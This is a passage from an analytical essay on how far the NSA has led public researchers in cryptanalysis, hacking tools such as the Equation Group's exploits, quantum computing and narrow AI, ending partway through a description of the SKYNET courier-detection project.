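The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher for secure telephones and similar equipment. The government announced it in 1993 but kept the algorithm secret until June 1998. Within a day of its release, Biham, Shamir and colleagues could attack a version with 16 of its 32 rounds. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had reached 31 rounds. They used impossible differentials, differences that can never occur at a given point in the cipher, so any key guess that produces one must be wrong. Their attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has extended it to all 32 rounds.

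Outsiders took 15 years after the publication of DES to find an attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key. They had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds less than a year after its publication, because they already had the methods. Financial Cryptography drew a different conclusion, calling the narrow margin "a clear sign that the NSA knew precisely where the limits were". On that reading, the agency already understood impossible differentials when it designed Skipjack, at least five years before outsiders published this attack. But 32 is also a conventional number of rounds, so the narrow margin could be a coincidence.

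Dual EC was a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. NIST published it as part of a standard in June 2006, with the NSA's backing. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together much like numbers. Anyone who knows a certain secret number linking the two points can predict all later output from a short stretch of it. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short conference talk in August 2007, but they did not claim that anyone had the number.

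Researchers outside the NSA warned of a possible backdoor in the Dual EC random number generator 14 months after the standard's publication. If the NSA planted one, it needed influence over standards but no advanced mathematics. Companies kept shipping products with Dual EC after the warning, and NIST dropped it only in April 2014, after newspapers had reported on leaked NSA documents that seemed to confirm the suspicion.

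Flame was spying software that security companies found in the Middle East in May 2012. It spread disguised as a Microsoft update, using a forged certificate, a digital document used to verify software. Its makers forged the certificate by finding a collision in MD5, an older hash function. In 2007, the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens and his colleagues had published a way to create such collisions, and at the end of 2008 they and others had used it to forge a certificate. Stevens examined Flame and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of this method. Press reports attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, but neither government confirmed it.

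The makers of Flame were therefore expert cryptanalysts, but academics had been doing the same kind of work in public for years. Their lead time on the variant cannot be measured, because outsiders learned of it from Flame itself.

| Case | Known in secret | Known in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Linear cryptanalysis | No evidence | 1993 | None known |
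| Flaw in SHA-0 | By April 1994 | 1997 to 1998 | 3 to 4 years, if the NSA had the same attack |
| Impossible differentials against Skipjack | By 1993, if the narrow margin was deliberate | 1998 | 5 years or more, or none |
| Possible trap door in Dual EC | By June 2006, if deliberate | August 2007 | At least 14 months |
| Flame's MD5 variant | By May 2012 | Learned from Flame | Unknown |

The gaps do get shorter, but the evidence for a trend is weak because only two cases, differential cryptanalysis and SHA-0, have reasonably firm dates on both sides.

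Speaking for himself at a conference in 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, said that the agency was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). He also said that the NSA had been losing ground to universities and companies for 20 years, according to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*. *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much* (Pickens) adds that Snow described a "huge gap" in the 1980s and said the two sides were now very close. His account matches the table, but he gave no examples that anyone could check. He had also worked in the directorate that protects American systems, so he may not have known everything the codebreakers could do.

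Shamir, who was on the same panel, doubted that the NSA had led in every area. He had searched the titles of hundreds of declassified articles from the agency's technical journals and found none on public-key cryptography. He asked Snow whether this showed that the NSA had been far behind. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same terms.

### Why the gap narrowed

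In the mid-1970s few academics worked on cryptography. Hellman told the same panel that his colleagues had called working on it a waste of time. They said the NSA had a huge budget and decades of experience, and would classify anything new he found. The NSA's reputation for being ahead may have helped keep it ahead by discouraging potential rivals.

Commercial demand changed that by giving researchers published ciphers to attack. A bank's cash machines led to DES, and in the following decade companies in several countries designed their own ciphers, which they had to publish to win customers' trust. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL prompted the first version of their method, and that Snefru, a hash function designed by Ralph Merkle, prompted its extension to hash functions. Snefru came with a $1,000 prize for breaking its weaker version, which their attack does in three minutes on a personal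 computer.

Published standards gave all researchers the same ciphers to attack. Biham and Shamir could draw on more than a decade of papers about DES, and Matsui could draw on Biham and Shamir. NIST chose a successor to DES through an open competition, and in 2000 it picked Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers. Heys notes that Rijndael and many of the other candidates used techniques specifically to resist differential and linear cryptanalysis. By then cipher designers everywhere were expected to know both methods, although the designers of DES had treated differential cryptanalysis as a national secret in the 1970s.

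The NSA always kept the advantage that Snow described: "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." An agency that reads everything published should rarely fall far behind the open literature, so the size of its lead depends on how much its own staff can add. As the number of outside researchers grew, the staff's discoveries were more likely to be ones that somebody else was about to make.

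### What may still be secret

The table can include only secrets that came out, so the gaps may seem to shrink because the most recent leads are still hidden. Leichter (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalls a specialist in algebraic geometry who left his university for the NSA in about 1975. That field includes the study of elliptic curves, which had no public use in cryptography until the mid-1980s. The story suggests that the NSA may have been interested in elliptic curves before then, but the evidence is weak, since the agency may simply have wanted a good mathematician.

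The best opportunity to look for hidden NSA leads came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many classified documents. One was the secret intelligence budget, in which James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Other documents described Bullrun, a program to defeat internet encryption. Its methods included influencing standards, persuading companies to weaken their products, stealing keys and using very fast computers. One project for influencing companies and their products cost about $250 million a year.

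The published documents did not reveal a mathematical break of any major modern cipher, and Snowden said that properly implemented encryption works. An agency that could easily break the mathematics would have less reason to spend so much on workarounds, though it would still need them for ciphers it could not break. But Snowden may never have had access to the most sensitive results, and journalists held back some of what they had.

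In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis—And Can We Resist It?*, Schneier considered what Clapper's phrase might refer to. He thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had some techniques against public-key systems that academics lacked, and he took its promotion of elliptic curves as a hint that it could break them more easily than others. That inference is doubtful, because the NSA had also approved elliptic curves for protecting American top-secret information. He advised using longer keys, which would protect users against any hidden advance short of a complete break.

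Other parts of signals intelligence may have kept a larger lead. Diffie told the 2010 panel that intercepting real communications raises many problems that outsiders cannot legally study. Matt Blaze wrote on a mailing list in 2008 that he suspected many of the NSA's mathematicians worked on subjects such as signal processing, searching databases and machine learning. Cryptography by then had an advanced civilian research community competing with the agency, but he suspected that some of these other problems did not. He also saw hints in declassified papers from the 1970s that the agency already had large automatic systems for picking Morse code out of wide bands of radio traffic.

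## The Equation Group's hacking tools and public security research

An agency that cannot break a cipher can still read the messages if it breaks into a computer that holds them unencrypted. To break in, it needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the computer's software. The best-documented American collection of such tools belonged to the Equation Group, a hacking operation that most specialists link to the NSA. Security companies, academics, criminals and rival states all search the same software for flaws, so the group had far more competition than the codebreakers of the 1970s.

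### The evidence for a link to the NSA

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) named the group for its fondness for encryption and described it as the most advanced attacker the Moscow security company had seen. The group had been active since 2001, and perhaps since 1996. Kaspersky's analysts discovered it on a computer in the Middle East that already carried spyware from five other groups. While studying spyware from one of the five, they found a module that belonged to none of them.

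The company did not name a government, but several clues point to the United States. The programmers left the word GROK in a module that records keystrokes, and NSA documents published by *Der Spiegel* mention a keylogger of that name. The module's build date is August 2011, about two years before Edward Snowden's leaks, so a forger would have needed inside knowledge or had to fake the date. Log entries left in other modules have timestamps four hours behind Greenwich, which matches summer time on the US East Coast (and in a few other places). The Equation Group could also hide an implant in a hard drive's firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive, an unusual ability shared by IRATEMONK, an implant listed in a leaked NSA product catalogue.

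*Equation Group*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of hacking operations, reports that many people believe the NSA or another state body was responsible. TechTarget describes the group as "widely understood" to be part of the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit. The attribution is probably right, since the code name and the catalogue are hard to explain otherwise.

### Simple tools first, the best tools last

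The group rarely used its best tools on a new target. It began with DoubleFantasy, a small program that let the operators check whether they had reached the right person and kept a backdoor into the computer. They removed the program if the target was of no interest. Otherwise they installed a larger platform, either EquationDrug or its successor GrayFish, which gave them full control of the computer. EquationDrug accepted modules for particular jobs, and Kaspersky found 35 of them. The rarest module, found on only a few victims' computers, rewrote the hard drive's firmware so that the infection survived even if the owner wiped the disk and reinstalled everything.

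Every infection gives a defender a chance to capture the code, find the flaw it uses and get that flaw fixed. Staged deployment protects the most valuable tools by exposing the least valuable program to most of that risk. GrayFish was further protected because its contents could be decrypted only on the victim's own machine, and the whole platform destroyed itself if anything went wrong at startup.

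Outsiders see an agency's ordinary tools much more often than its best ones. Kaspersky's analysts found only four major versions of the Equation Group's DoubleFantasy malware, although the version numbers had reached 13, and concluded that they were probably seeing a small part of the group's activity. They counted just over 500 victims but guessed that the true total was in the tens of thousands, because the tools were built to delete themselves. By 2015 the group may have had better tools that no outsider had found.

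### The record, tool by tool

| Tool or flaw | In the group's hands | Known or fixed outside | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanny: flaw that let it spread on USB sticks | July 2008 | 2010, through Stuxnet | About 2 years |
| Fanny: flaw that gave it more control of the computer | July 2008 | 2009, when Microsoft fixed it | About 1 year |
| Hard-drive firmware module | June 2010 or earlier | February 2015 or earlier | Unknown |
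| EpMe, a Windows exploit | 2013 | March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw | About 4 years |
| Flaw behind EternalRomance and EternalSynergy | By March 2016, if a rival copied it | March 2017, when Microsoft fixed it | At least 1 year |
| EternalBlue | No firm date | April 2017, when it leaked | Unknown |

The dates on the right are mostly firm, because patches, leaks and published reports leave a public record. The dates on the left are less certain. The 2008 and 2010 dates come from timestamps that the programmers' software wrote into the files, and anyone can alter a timestamp. The 2013 date for EpMe comes from the security company Check Point.

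Fanny was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It gathered information about networks with no internet connection. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, later used the same two flaws. Kaspersky concluded that the teams behind the two worms were either the same or working closely together, so Fanny's earlier use of the flaws doesn't show that its team was a year or two ahead of Stuxnet's. The useful comparison is with security researchers, who learned of the USB flaw when they analyzed Stuxnet in 2010. According to Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation*, they also noticed at the time that older malware had used the flaw, but very few people paid it much attention. Researchers therefore had evidence of Fanny for more than four years before anyone published an explanation of where it came from.

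The firmware module impressed Kaspersky more than anything else in the collection. The 2010 version worked on six categories of drive and the 2013 version on twelve, from most of the large manufacturers. The company thought the technique was beyond most other advanced hacking groups. The earlier module was already labelled version 3, so the group had probably started work well before June 2010. The lead would have ended before Kaspersky's report in February 2015 if an academic or hobbyist had shown the same technique earlier. The 4 years and 8 months between those dates could therefore understate or overstate the lead.

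EternalBlue, the group's most famous exploit, has a firm end date but no firm start date, so its place in the table is weak evidence of how far ahead the group was.

Few of these intervals are strictly lead times, because researchers learned of the USB flaw from Stuxnet and of EternalBlue from a leak. The intervals measure how long a flaw stayed useful, and nobody can tell when outsiders would have found it on their own.

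### How long a secret flaw lasts

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) tried to answer that question for a whole stockpile. Working at RAND, an American research institute, they obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half were still publicly unknown. The dates for 127 of the exploits were good enough to estimate how long an exploit lasts.

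The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stockpile. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of a long life among the features they tested, such as the type of flaw or the system it affected. If that result holds for agencies, they cannot select flaws for their stockpiles that will last longer.

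Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They collected more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

If outsiders find a fixed share r of a stockpile each year, the share they haven't found after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7% a year, the stockpile has a half-life of roughly 12 years, because outsiders would have found about half of it by then (0.943^12 ≈ 0.49).

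| Share found by others each year | Basis | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 11.8 years |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 6.1 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 5.1 years |
| 15% | A round figure within their range | 4.3 years |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 2.8 years |

The 12-year figure is probably too long even for the RAND data. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life of 6.9 years with a model in which the risk of losing an exploit stays constant. The half-life in such a model is 69% of the average life, or 4.8 years here. The 5.7% is a median of widely varying yearly figures, so it doesn't reflect the worst years. By this estimate, the two studies are closer than they appear from their headline numbers.

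The higher rates also have limitations. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and Herr and colleagues could not follow a flaw once a fix was public, so nobody knows whether the same annual rate would continue for years. The study also counted rediscoveries by any two finders, including Google's automated testing system, whereas the RAND exploits came from specialists whose stock may resemble an agency's more closely. Most of those exploits were for closed software, chiefly Microsoft's, while all four public projects were open source.

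Both teams were cautious about applying their results to the NSA. In their paper's first version, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They removed this estimate from the revised version because nobody outside government knows what sort of flaws the agencies keep.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out another gap in the RAND study, which measures how often a flaw becomes public. The main worry about hoarding is that a hostile agency will find the same flaw and keep it secret too. People in the trade also disagree about how long exploits last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit vendor Exodus, put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Ablon and Bogart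 found a similar average, 1.4 years, for exploits that their source had bought from third parties.

### When AI looks for old flaws

Both data sets end by 2017, before general models could do this kind of work. Ablon and Bogart attribute the low overlap partly to private exploit developers and public researchers looking for different flaws with different methods. If both sides now use similar AI models, their searches will overlap more. Herr and colleagues made the same point about automated testing tools, which attackers are more likely to have if the tools are widely available.

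If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery to 50%, half of a stockpile of vulnerabilities would be gone in a year. At 90%, half would be gone in less than four months. Nobody has shown that rates are this high, but in April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt thought it more likely than not that AI systems would soon produce working attacks on major consumer programs. Systems that can build such attacks can also help software companies find and fix the flaws first.

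Faster searching would not necessarily leave an agency worse off, because the agency can also run the models, as the NSA did with Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, and replace old exploits with new ones. An agency that can find new flaws on demand has less need for a stockpile. Even before AI, BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

Some old flaws would also remain useful to attackers. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in software whose maker no longer issues updates, so discovery does not lead to a fix. Many users also wait months to install fixes. AI would probably eliminate flaws in Chrome long before it removed many from a factory control system that its maker no longer updates.

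### How rivals got the tools

The Equation Group lost some of its best tools to theft and copying. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing files and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, thinks they were probably Russian hackers with ties to the government. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU's institutions, dates the main release to 14 April 2017. That release included EternalBlue and a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which let an operator load more software onto a computer.

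Criminals and states could use the tools immediately. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using EternalBlue, so its creators did not need the skill to find the flaw themselves. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that WannaCry and a later attack, NotPetya, both used leaked tools and each did billions of dollars of damage.

At least one group had some of the tools more than a year before the main leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 by the hacking group of that name, which other researchers link to China. The group used a newer version of DoublePulsar than the leaked one. It did not use the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it had only part of the collection. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic recorded during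 an Equation Group attack, but could not rule out that they came from a badly secured server or an insider.

Buckeye's exploit needed two flaws, and the second was a Windows zero-day that does not appear in the Equation Group's leaked tools. Microsoft fixed that flaw only in March 2019, three years after Buckeye's first known use of it. Because Buckeye could keep its own zero-day secret for so long, it was not far behind the Equation Group in skill, even if it had copied the rest.

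Another Chinese group, APT31, copied EpMe even earlier. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) traced an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31 back to the American original. Check Point, where both worked, says in its summary, *Jian*, that APT31 made the copy in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) dates the copy's first use to 2014. Either way, the Equation Group had the exploit to itself for at most about two years. Lockheed Martin's security staff reported the copy to Microsoft, so APT31 may have used an American exploit against an American target.

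The Equation Group also copied from rivals. Kaspersky found that the Equation Group had captured an exploit from the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks on Google and other American companies, and had used it against government users in Afghanistan. Any exploit used in the field can end up with the target or with someone watching the network. The NSA had to send an exploit to the target's computer to gain anything from it, whereas it could use its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis for years without revealing it to anyone.

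### A hoard of flaws and a lead in science

A zero-day works against one program until its maker fixes the flaw, whereas a new method of cryptanalysis works against many ciphers, including some that nobody has designed yet. Finding a zero-day doesn't take especially rare skill, and Ablon and Bogart thought that any serious attacker could get an affordable one for almost any target. A large stockpile therefore shows that an agency has spent years looking for flaws or buying them, but not that it knows any computer science that outsiders lack.

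The encryption in the Equation Group's tools fits this view, because the ciphers that Kaspersky identified, including RC5, RC6 and AES, were public. This is weak evidence, because an agency would be foolish to put a secret cipher into software that its targets might capture. Flame is a better example of spyware that depended on new mathematics, since it used an unpublished attack on MD5.

Much of the group's advantage was engineering. To rewrite the firmware of a dozen categories of drive, someone had to work out each manufacturer's undocumented commands. EquationDrug was in development for ten years. Such work also needs constant upkeep, because software updates break exploits. A later RAND report on a US military cyber weapons program found that minor updates arrived on average every 20 days for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. It estimated that keeping at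 least five weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or up to $15 million per weapon per year, which a large technology company could afford.

After a scientific conference in Houston, some participants were posted discs of the proceedings infected with the Equation Group's DoubleFantasy malware. Kaspersky's analysts believed that somebody other than the organisers had intercepted the discs on the way and swapped them. A frontier lab could hire people able to write such software, but it could not legally use it this way, because tampering with the post and breaking into the participants' computers are crimes. The NSA can get legal authority for operations of this kind, which lets it build up years of practice against real targets.

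## The NSA's quantum computing program in the Snowden papers

Physicists and computer scientists long wondered whether the NSA was ahead of them in quantum computing, as it had once been in codebreaking. In January 2014 the *Washington Post* published two internal NSA documents on the subject from the Snowden files. Outsiders could then compare the secret program with open research while both were still under way, and they found little sign that the NSA was ahead.

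### What a quantum computer would do to encryption

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. In an interview with Lee (2014), *Confused About the NSA's Quantum Computing Project?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, explained that measuring a quantum computer gives only one answer, which could be random. He therefore rejected the description, common among journalists, of a machine that tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel each other out, as waves can, so that the measurement probably gives a right one. Few problems have a structure that allows this, but in 1994 Peter Shor showed that factoring is one of them.

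Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. The public key in the earlier example of Cocks's scheme was 77. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 77, the remainders repeat every 30 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^15 leaves a remainder of 43. Of the numbers on either side of 43, 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11. If this fails for powers of 2, it will usually work for powers of some other number. The only hard step is finding the length of the cycle. For a number of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, no ordinary computer can do this in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could.

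Such a quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, which by Aaronson's estimate made up 99.9% of the public-key cryptography in use. Most ciphers that rely on a shared key would survive. An agency would want to have one first and keep it secret, because targets who knew about it could switch to other methods. In Cartwright (2014), *NSA keys into quantum computing*, the physicist Raymond Laflamme points out that agencies already store encrypted traffic, which a machine built ten years later could still decrypt.

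### The two documents

One of the Snowden documents is an extract from the secret intelligence budget. *NSA Seeks to Build Quantum Computer* (Rich and Gellman, 2014) reported that the quantum work was part of a $79.7 million research program called Penetrating Hard Targets. The published pages do not show how much of that money went to quantum computing, but PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that could crack world's encryptions* (2014) reported the same day that the agency was investing nearly $80 million in building a quantum computer.

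The NSA program described in the Snowden papers had not yet built a quantum computer. NSA's *Excerpts from the "black budget," Volume 2* describes the program's purpose as basic research "to determine if, and how, a cryptologically useful quantum computer can be built." The target for the 2013 fiscal year was complete control of two semiconductor qubits, along with dynamical decoupling, which protects qubits from noise. The wider program also aimed to steer commercial products and standards in ways that would help the agency eavesdrop.

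The extract describes a second project, Owning the Net, which looked for ways to control an adversary's network equipment. Its quantum research concerned attacks on quantum key distribution, a method of sharing keys by sending photons through fiber-optic cables. Rich and Gellman wrote that the project was developing quantum attacks on encryption like RSA, but the published text doesn't mention such attacks.

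Rich and Gellman also reported that the NSA did some of its research in large metal rooms that block electromagnetic energy. According to a document they quote, the experiments would not run without the rooms. Every quantum laboratory has to isolate its qubits, because contact with the surroundings destroys the information they hold. The rooms may also have been partly for security.

In the other document, the NSA's *Classification Guide for NSA/CSS Quantum Computing Research* (2011), the agency set out which work its staff had to keep secret. It left basic research unclassified and described the open programs it funded as "the major source of new ideas". Secrecy began at any of three thresholds:

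- a detailed engineering design for 51 or more physical qubits
- a working device with 21 or more high-quality physical qubits
- three or more working logical qubits, each of which is a group of physical qubits arranged so that the machine can detect and correct their errors

The NSA expected to change these numbers as open research advanced. A year earlier, physicists at the University of Innsbruck had entangled 14 qubits, linking them into a single quantum state. The agency therefore seems to have set its threshold for working devices a little above the best public result. The guide does not show that the agency had a 21-qubit device.

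### Comparison with open laboratories

The NSA hoped to control two qubits three years after Innsbruck had entangled 14, so it was behind by qubit count. But the Innsbruck qubits were atoms, and semiconductor qubits are a different technology. Cartwright notes that open laboratories had demonstrated only single qubits in silicon by then, so the NSA might have been ahead in that branch if it had met its target. Jonathan Home, a physicist at ETH Zurich, thought the mention of dynamical decoupling pointed to an ordinary semiconductor such as silicon. He could see why a manager might choose it, because large arrays of silicon devices are easy to make, but he thought error correction would be harder to achieve with it.

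The number of qubits was also a poor measure of progress. Aaronson told Lee that many laboratories were still working with one, two or three qubits, as they had 15 years earlier, but that the qubits were much better. Adding qubits would achieve little until they were good enough for error correction to remove errors faster than new ones appeared. The Canadian company D-Wave had taken the opposite approach and sold a $10 million machine in 2012, but the machine was designed in a way that meant it could not run Shor's algorithm.

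Rich and Gellman concluded that the NSA saw itself as "neck and neck" with laboratories sponsored by the European Union and the Swiss government. They based this at least partly on an NSA document that said the "geographic scope" had narrowed to the EU and Switzerland. As quoted, that sentence could describe only which foreign research the agency was watching. Seth Lloyd of MIT thought the focus made sense because Europe had caught up with the United States over the previous decade. He called control of two qubits "a pretty small step" towards a large machine, and thought the NSA was at least five years from having the computer it wanted.

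Aaronson thought the NSA was unlikely to be far ahead without anybody knowing. He and his colleagues knew who the best experimentalists were. The agency was talking to them and funding them, but it had not hired them away in large numbers, the way the Manhattan Project had hired physicists. Nobody yet knew which design would work, so an agency could not succeed through spending alone. He also took the agency's reliance on workarounds as a sign that it could not break strong encryption.

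### How far the papers support parity

The documents cover only part of the NSA's work at one point in time. The budget extract lists goals but does not show whether the agency met them. The classification guide explicitly excludes any large-scale program to build a codebreaking quantum computer, and its rules made even the nonexistence of such a program top secret. The absence of such a program from Snowden's files is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

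A secret large quantum computer in 2013 is very hard to reconcile with the budget, which shows that the NSA was paying researchers to find out whether one was possible. If another part of the agency already had one, it was hiding that from those researchers. The machine would also have needed vast numbers of good qubits when the best public experiments had about a dozen. The agency as a whole was therefore most likely at rough parity with public research, with a possible small lead in silicon.

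### Company machines and falling estimates

In 2015 the NSA announced a move toward quantum-resistant cryptography, public-key methods that no known quantum algorithm can break. The announcement was not good evidence of a breakthrough, because the 2011 guide already listed designing such methods among the agency's aims. TechRadar's *NSA doesn't think quantum computers can break public key encryption* reports that the agency later treated attacks on real systems as currently infeasible in a Q&A. This reassurance is not good evidence that the NSA had no machine, because under the 2011 guide any finding that quantum computers were or were not useful for its codebreaking would have been secret.

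Meanwhile, companies took over much of the most advanced hardware work. Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that by the end of 2025, several types of machine could perform operations on pairs of qubits with more than 99.9% accuracy, around the level at which error correction becomes worthwhile. He named Google and Quantinuum as the makers of some of the most impressive machines. In the comments on a later post, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he estimated that the best devices had hundreds of qubits and ran thousands of operations.

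Researchers have also lowered their estimates of the machine needed to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key, a common size. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the older estimates. Craig Gidney's 2025 paper *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. Earlier methods used about three logical qubits for each bit of the number, or some 6,100 in total. A newer method needed only about half a logical qubit per bit, but took 2 trillion basic operations instead of 3 billion. Gidney kept most of that saving in qubits while using far fewer operations than the newer method.

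In 2026 most of the savings came from better error-correcting codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) used such codes in a design that performs an error-correction cycle every millionth of a second. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) applied them to machines that use individual atoms as qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a superconducting qubit that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error.

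| Date of estimate | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | Google |
| 2019 | 20 million | Google |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Gidney |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Webster and colleagues |
| March 2026 | About 67,000 to 102,000 | *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |

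These estimates assume different hardware, so they do not measure progress on a single machine. The lowest assumes that the suppressed type of error never occurs. Under a less favourable assumption, it roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits. A small machine may also be slow. The cat-qubit design would take 3.14 days with 23,000 qubits, or 1.25 hours with 611,000. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) argues that several hundred thousand qubits is a more realistic target for machines that use atoms as qubits, partly because the new codes can take a long time to decode.

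In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson wrote that hardware experts whose judgment he trusted more than his own thought a codebreaking quantum computer should be possible by around 2029. He did not commit to that date himself. Schneier (2026) did not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that date.

### Signs of a hidden lead since 2014

Better algorithms would be easier to hide than hardware, because a few specialists can design them without a quantum computer. The NSA reserved the right in the 2011 guide to keep improvements to known algorithms secret, case by case, even when they came from its unclassified research. The agency could have known years ago that a machine far smaller than a billion qubits would be enough, but no public evidence shows that it did.

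Companies have begun to keep such results secret too. In March 2026 a Google team announced smaller circuits (sequences of quantum operations) for attacking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, but withheld the circuits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The team wrote a program that tests a secret circuit on 9,000 random inputs, and proved that a circuit of the stated size had passed. Aaronson doubted that withholding the circuits would help for long, because other groups now know that a smaller circuit exists. Some months earlier he had warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates altogether, and that they might already have done so. Cryptographers he respected told him that publishing was the right policy.

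A secret quantum circuit cannot break encryption without a quantum computer to run it. An article in Lawfare argues that a secret quantum computer is unlikely, because its builders would need enormous sums to stay far ahead of a well-funded industry, and because the field has few leading experts, who know one another. The second argument resembles one Aaronson made in 2014, but a government could work with experts who stay in their company jobs, and their colleagues might not notice.

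Meghji (2026), in *Has the Battle for Quantum Supremacy Already Been Lost?*, treats government deadlines as a clue to a possible hidden lead. Earlier NSA guidance had pointed to 2035 for the move to quantum-resistant methods, but in June 2026 an executive order gave agencies less time to protect their most important systems. The public estimates are enough to explain the change. Semafor reported that Google, which builds quantum computers and has its own view of how fast they are improving, had already called for the move to be complete by 2029.

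The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2026) recalls that in 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would do so by 2032. These estimates imply a lead of about three years for some secret program, though not necessarily the NSA's. Because they are forecasts, they give no evidence that such a program is already ahead.

The NSA's recent spending suggests that it relies on companies for much of the work of building quantum computers. On 30 June 2026 its Laboratory for Physical Sciences, the office that issued the 2011 guide, launched a program with the US Army to help American companies build them. The program will support commercial development plans, the supply of specialized parts, and research on algorithms and error correction (Ligon, 2026, *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*). The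 program does not rule out a secret NSA machine, since an agency that had one would also want reliable suppliers, but no public evidence since 2014 points to one.

Like frontier AI, quantum computing requires costly equipment, has few leading specialists and attracts heavy private investment. These conditions make it harder for an agency to get ahead unnoticed than it was when GCHQ's mathematicians needed only a good idea and an evening to work on it. But an unfinished effort is worth less in quantum computing than in AI. A quantum computer with half the qubits it needs cannot break a 2,048-bit key, so an agency slightly behind the leading companies would gain nothing for its codebreaking. An AI model slightly behind the best can still translate intercepts and search for software flaws, so an agency could have good reason to build one even with no hope of overtaking the labs.

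## AI that states have built for themselves: narrow tools against general models

The public has learned about the AI that intelligence agencies have built only from a leak, a few interviews with officials and one indiscreet lecture. Most of this information concerns narrow tools. In the cases described in enough detail to judge, the agency applied well-known methods to data that nobody outside it could get.

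### SKYNET

In 2012 the NSA was trying to identify al-Qaeda's couriers from the way they used their phones. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides on the project. The analysts had metadata from about 55 million phones in Pakistan, including the masts each phone had connected to. They also had the numbers of seven known couriers and wanted to find other people who behaved like them.

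They described each phone with 80 features, such as how often its owner travelled, and tried several ways of comparing phones. To test each method, they trained the program on six of the seven couriers and checked whether it could pick out the seventh courier's phone from among 100,000 random phones.

| Method | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged if the program catches half of the couriers | The same share of 55 million phones |
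|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the couriers' average behaviour | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with more training data | 0.008% | 4,400 |

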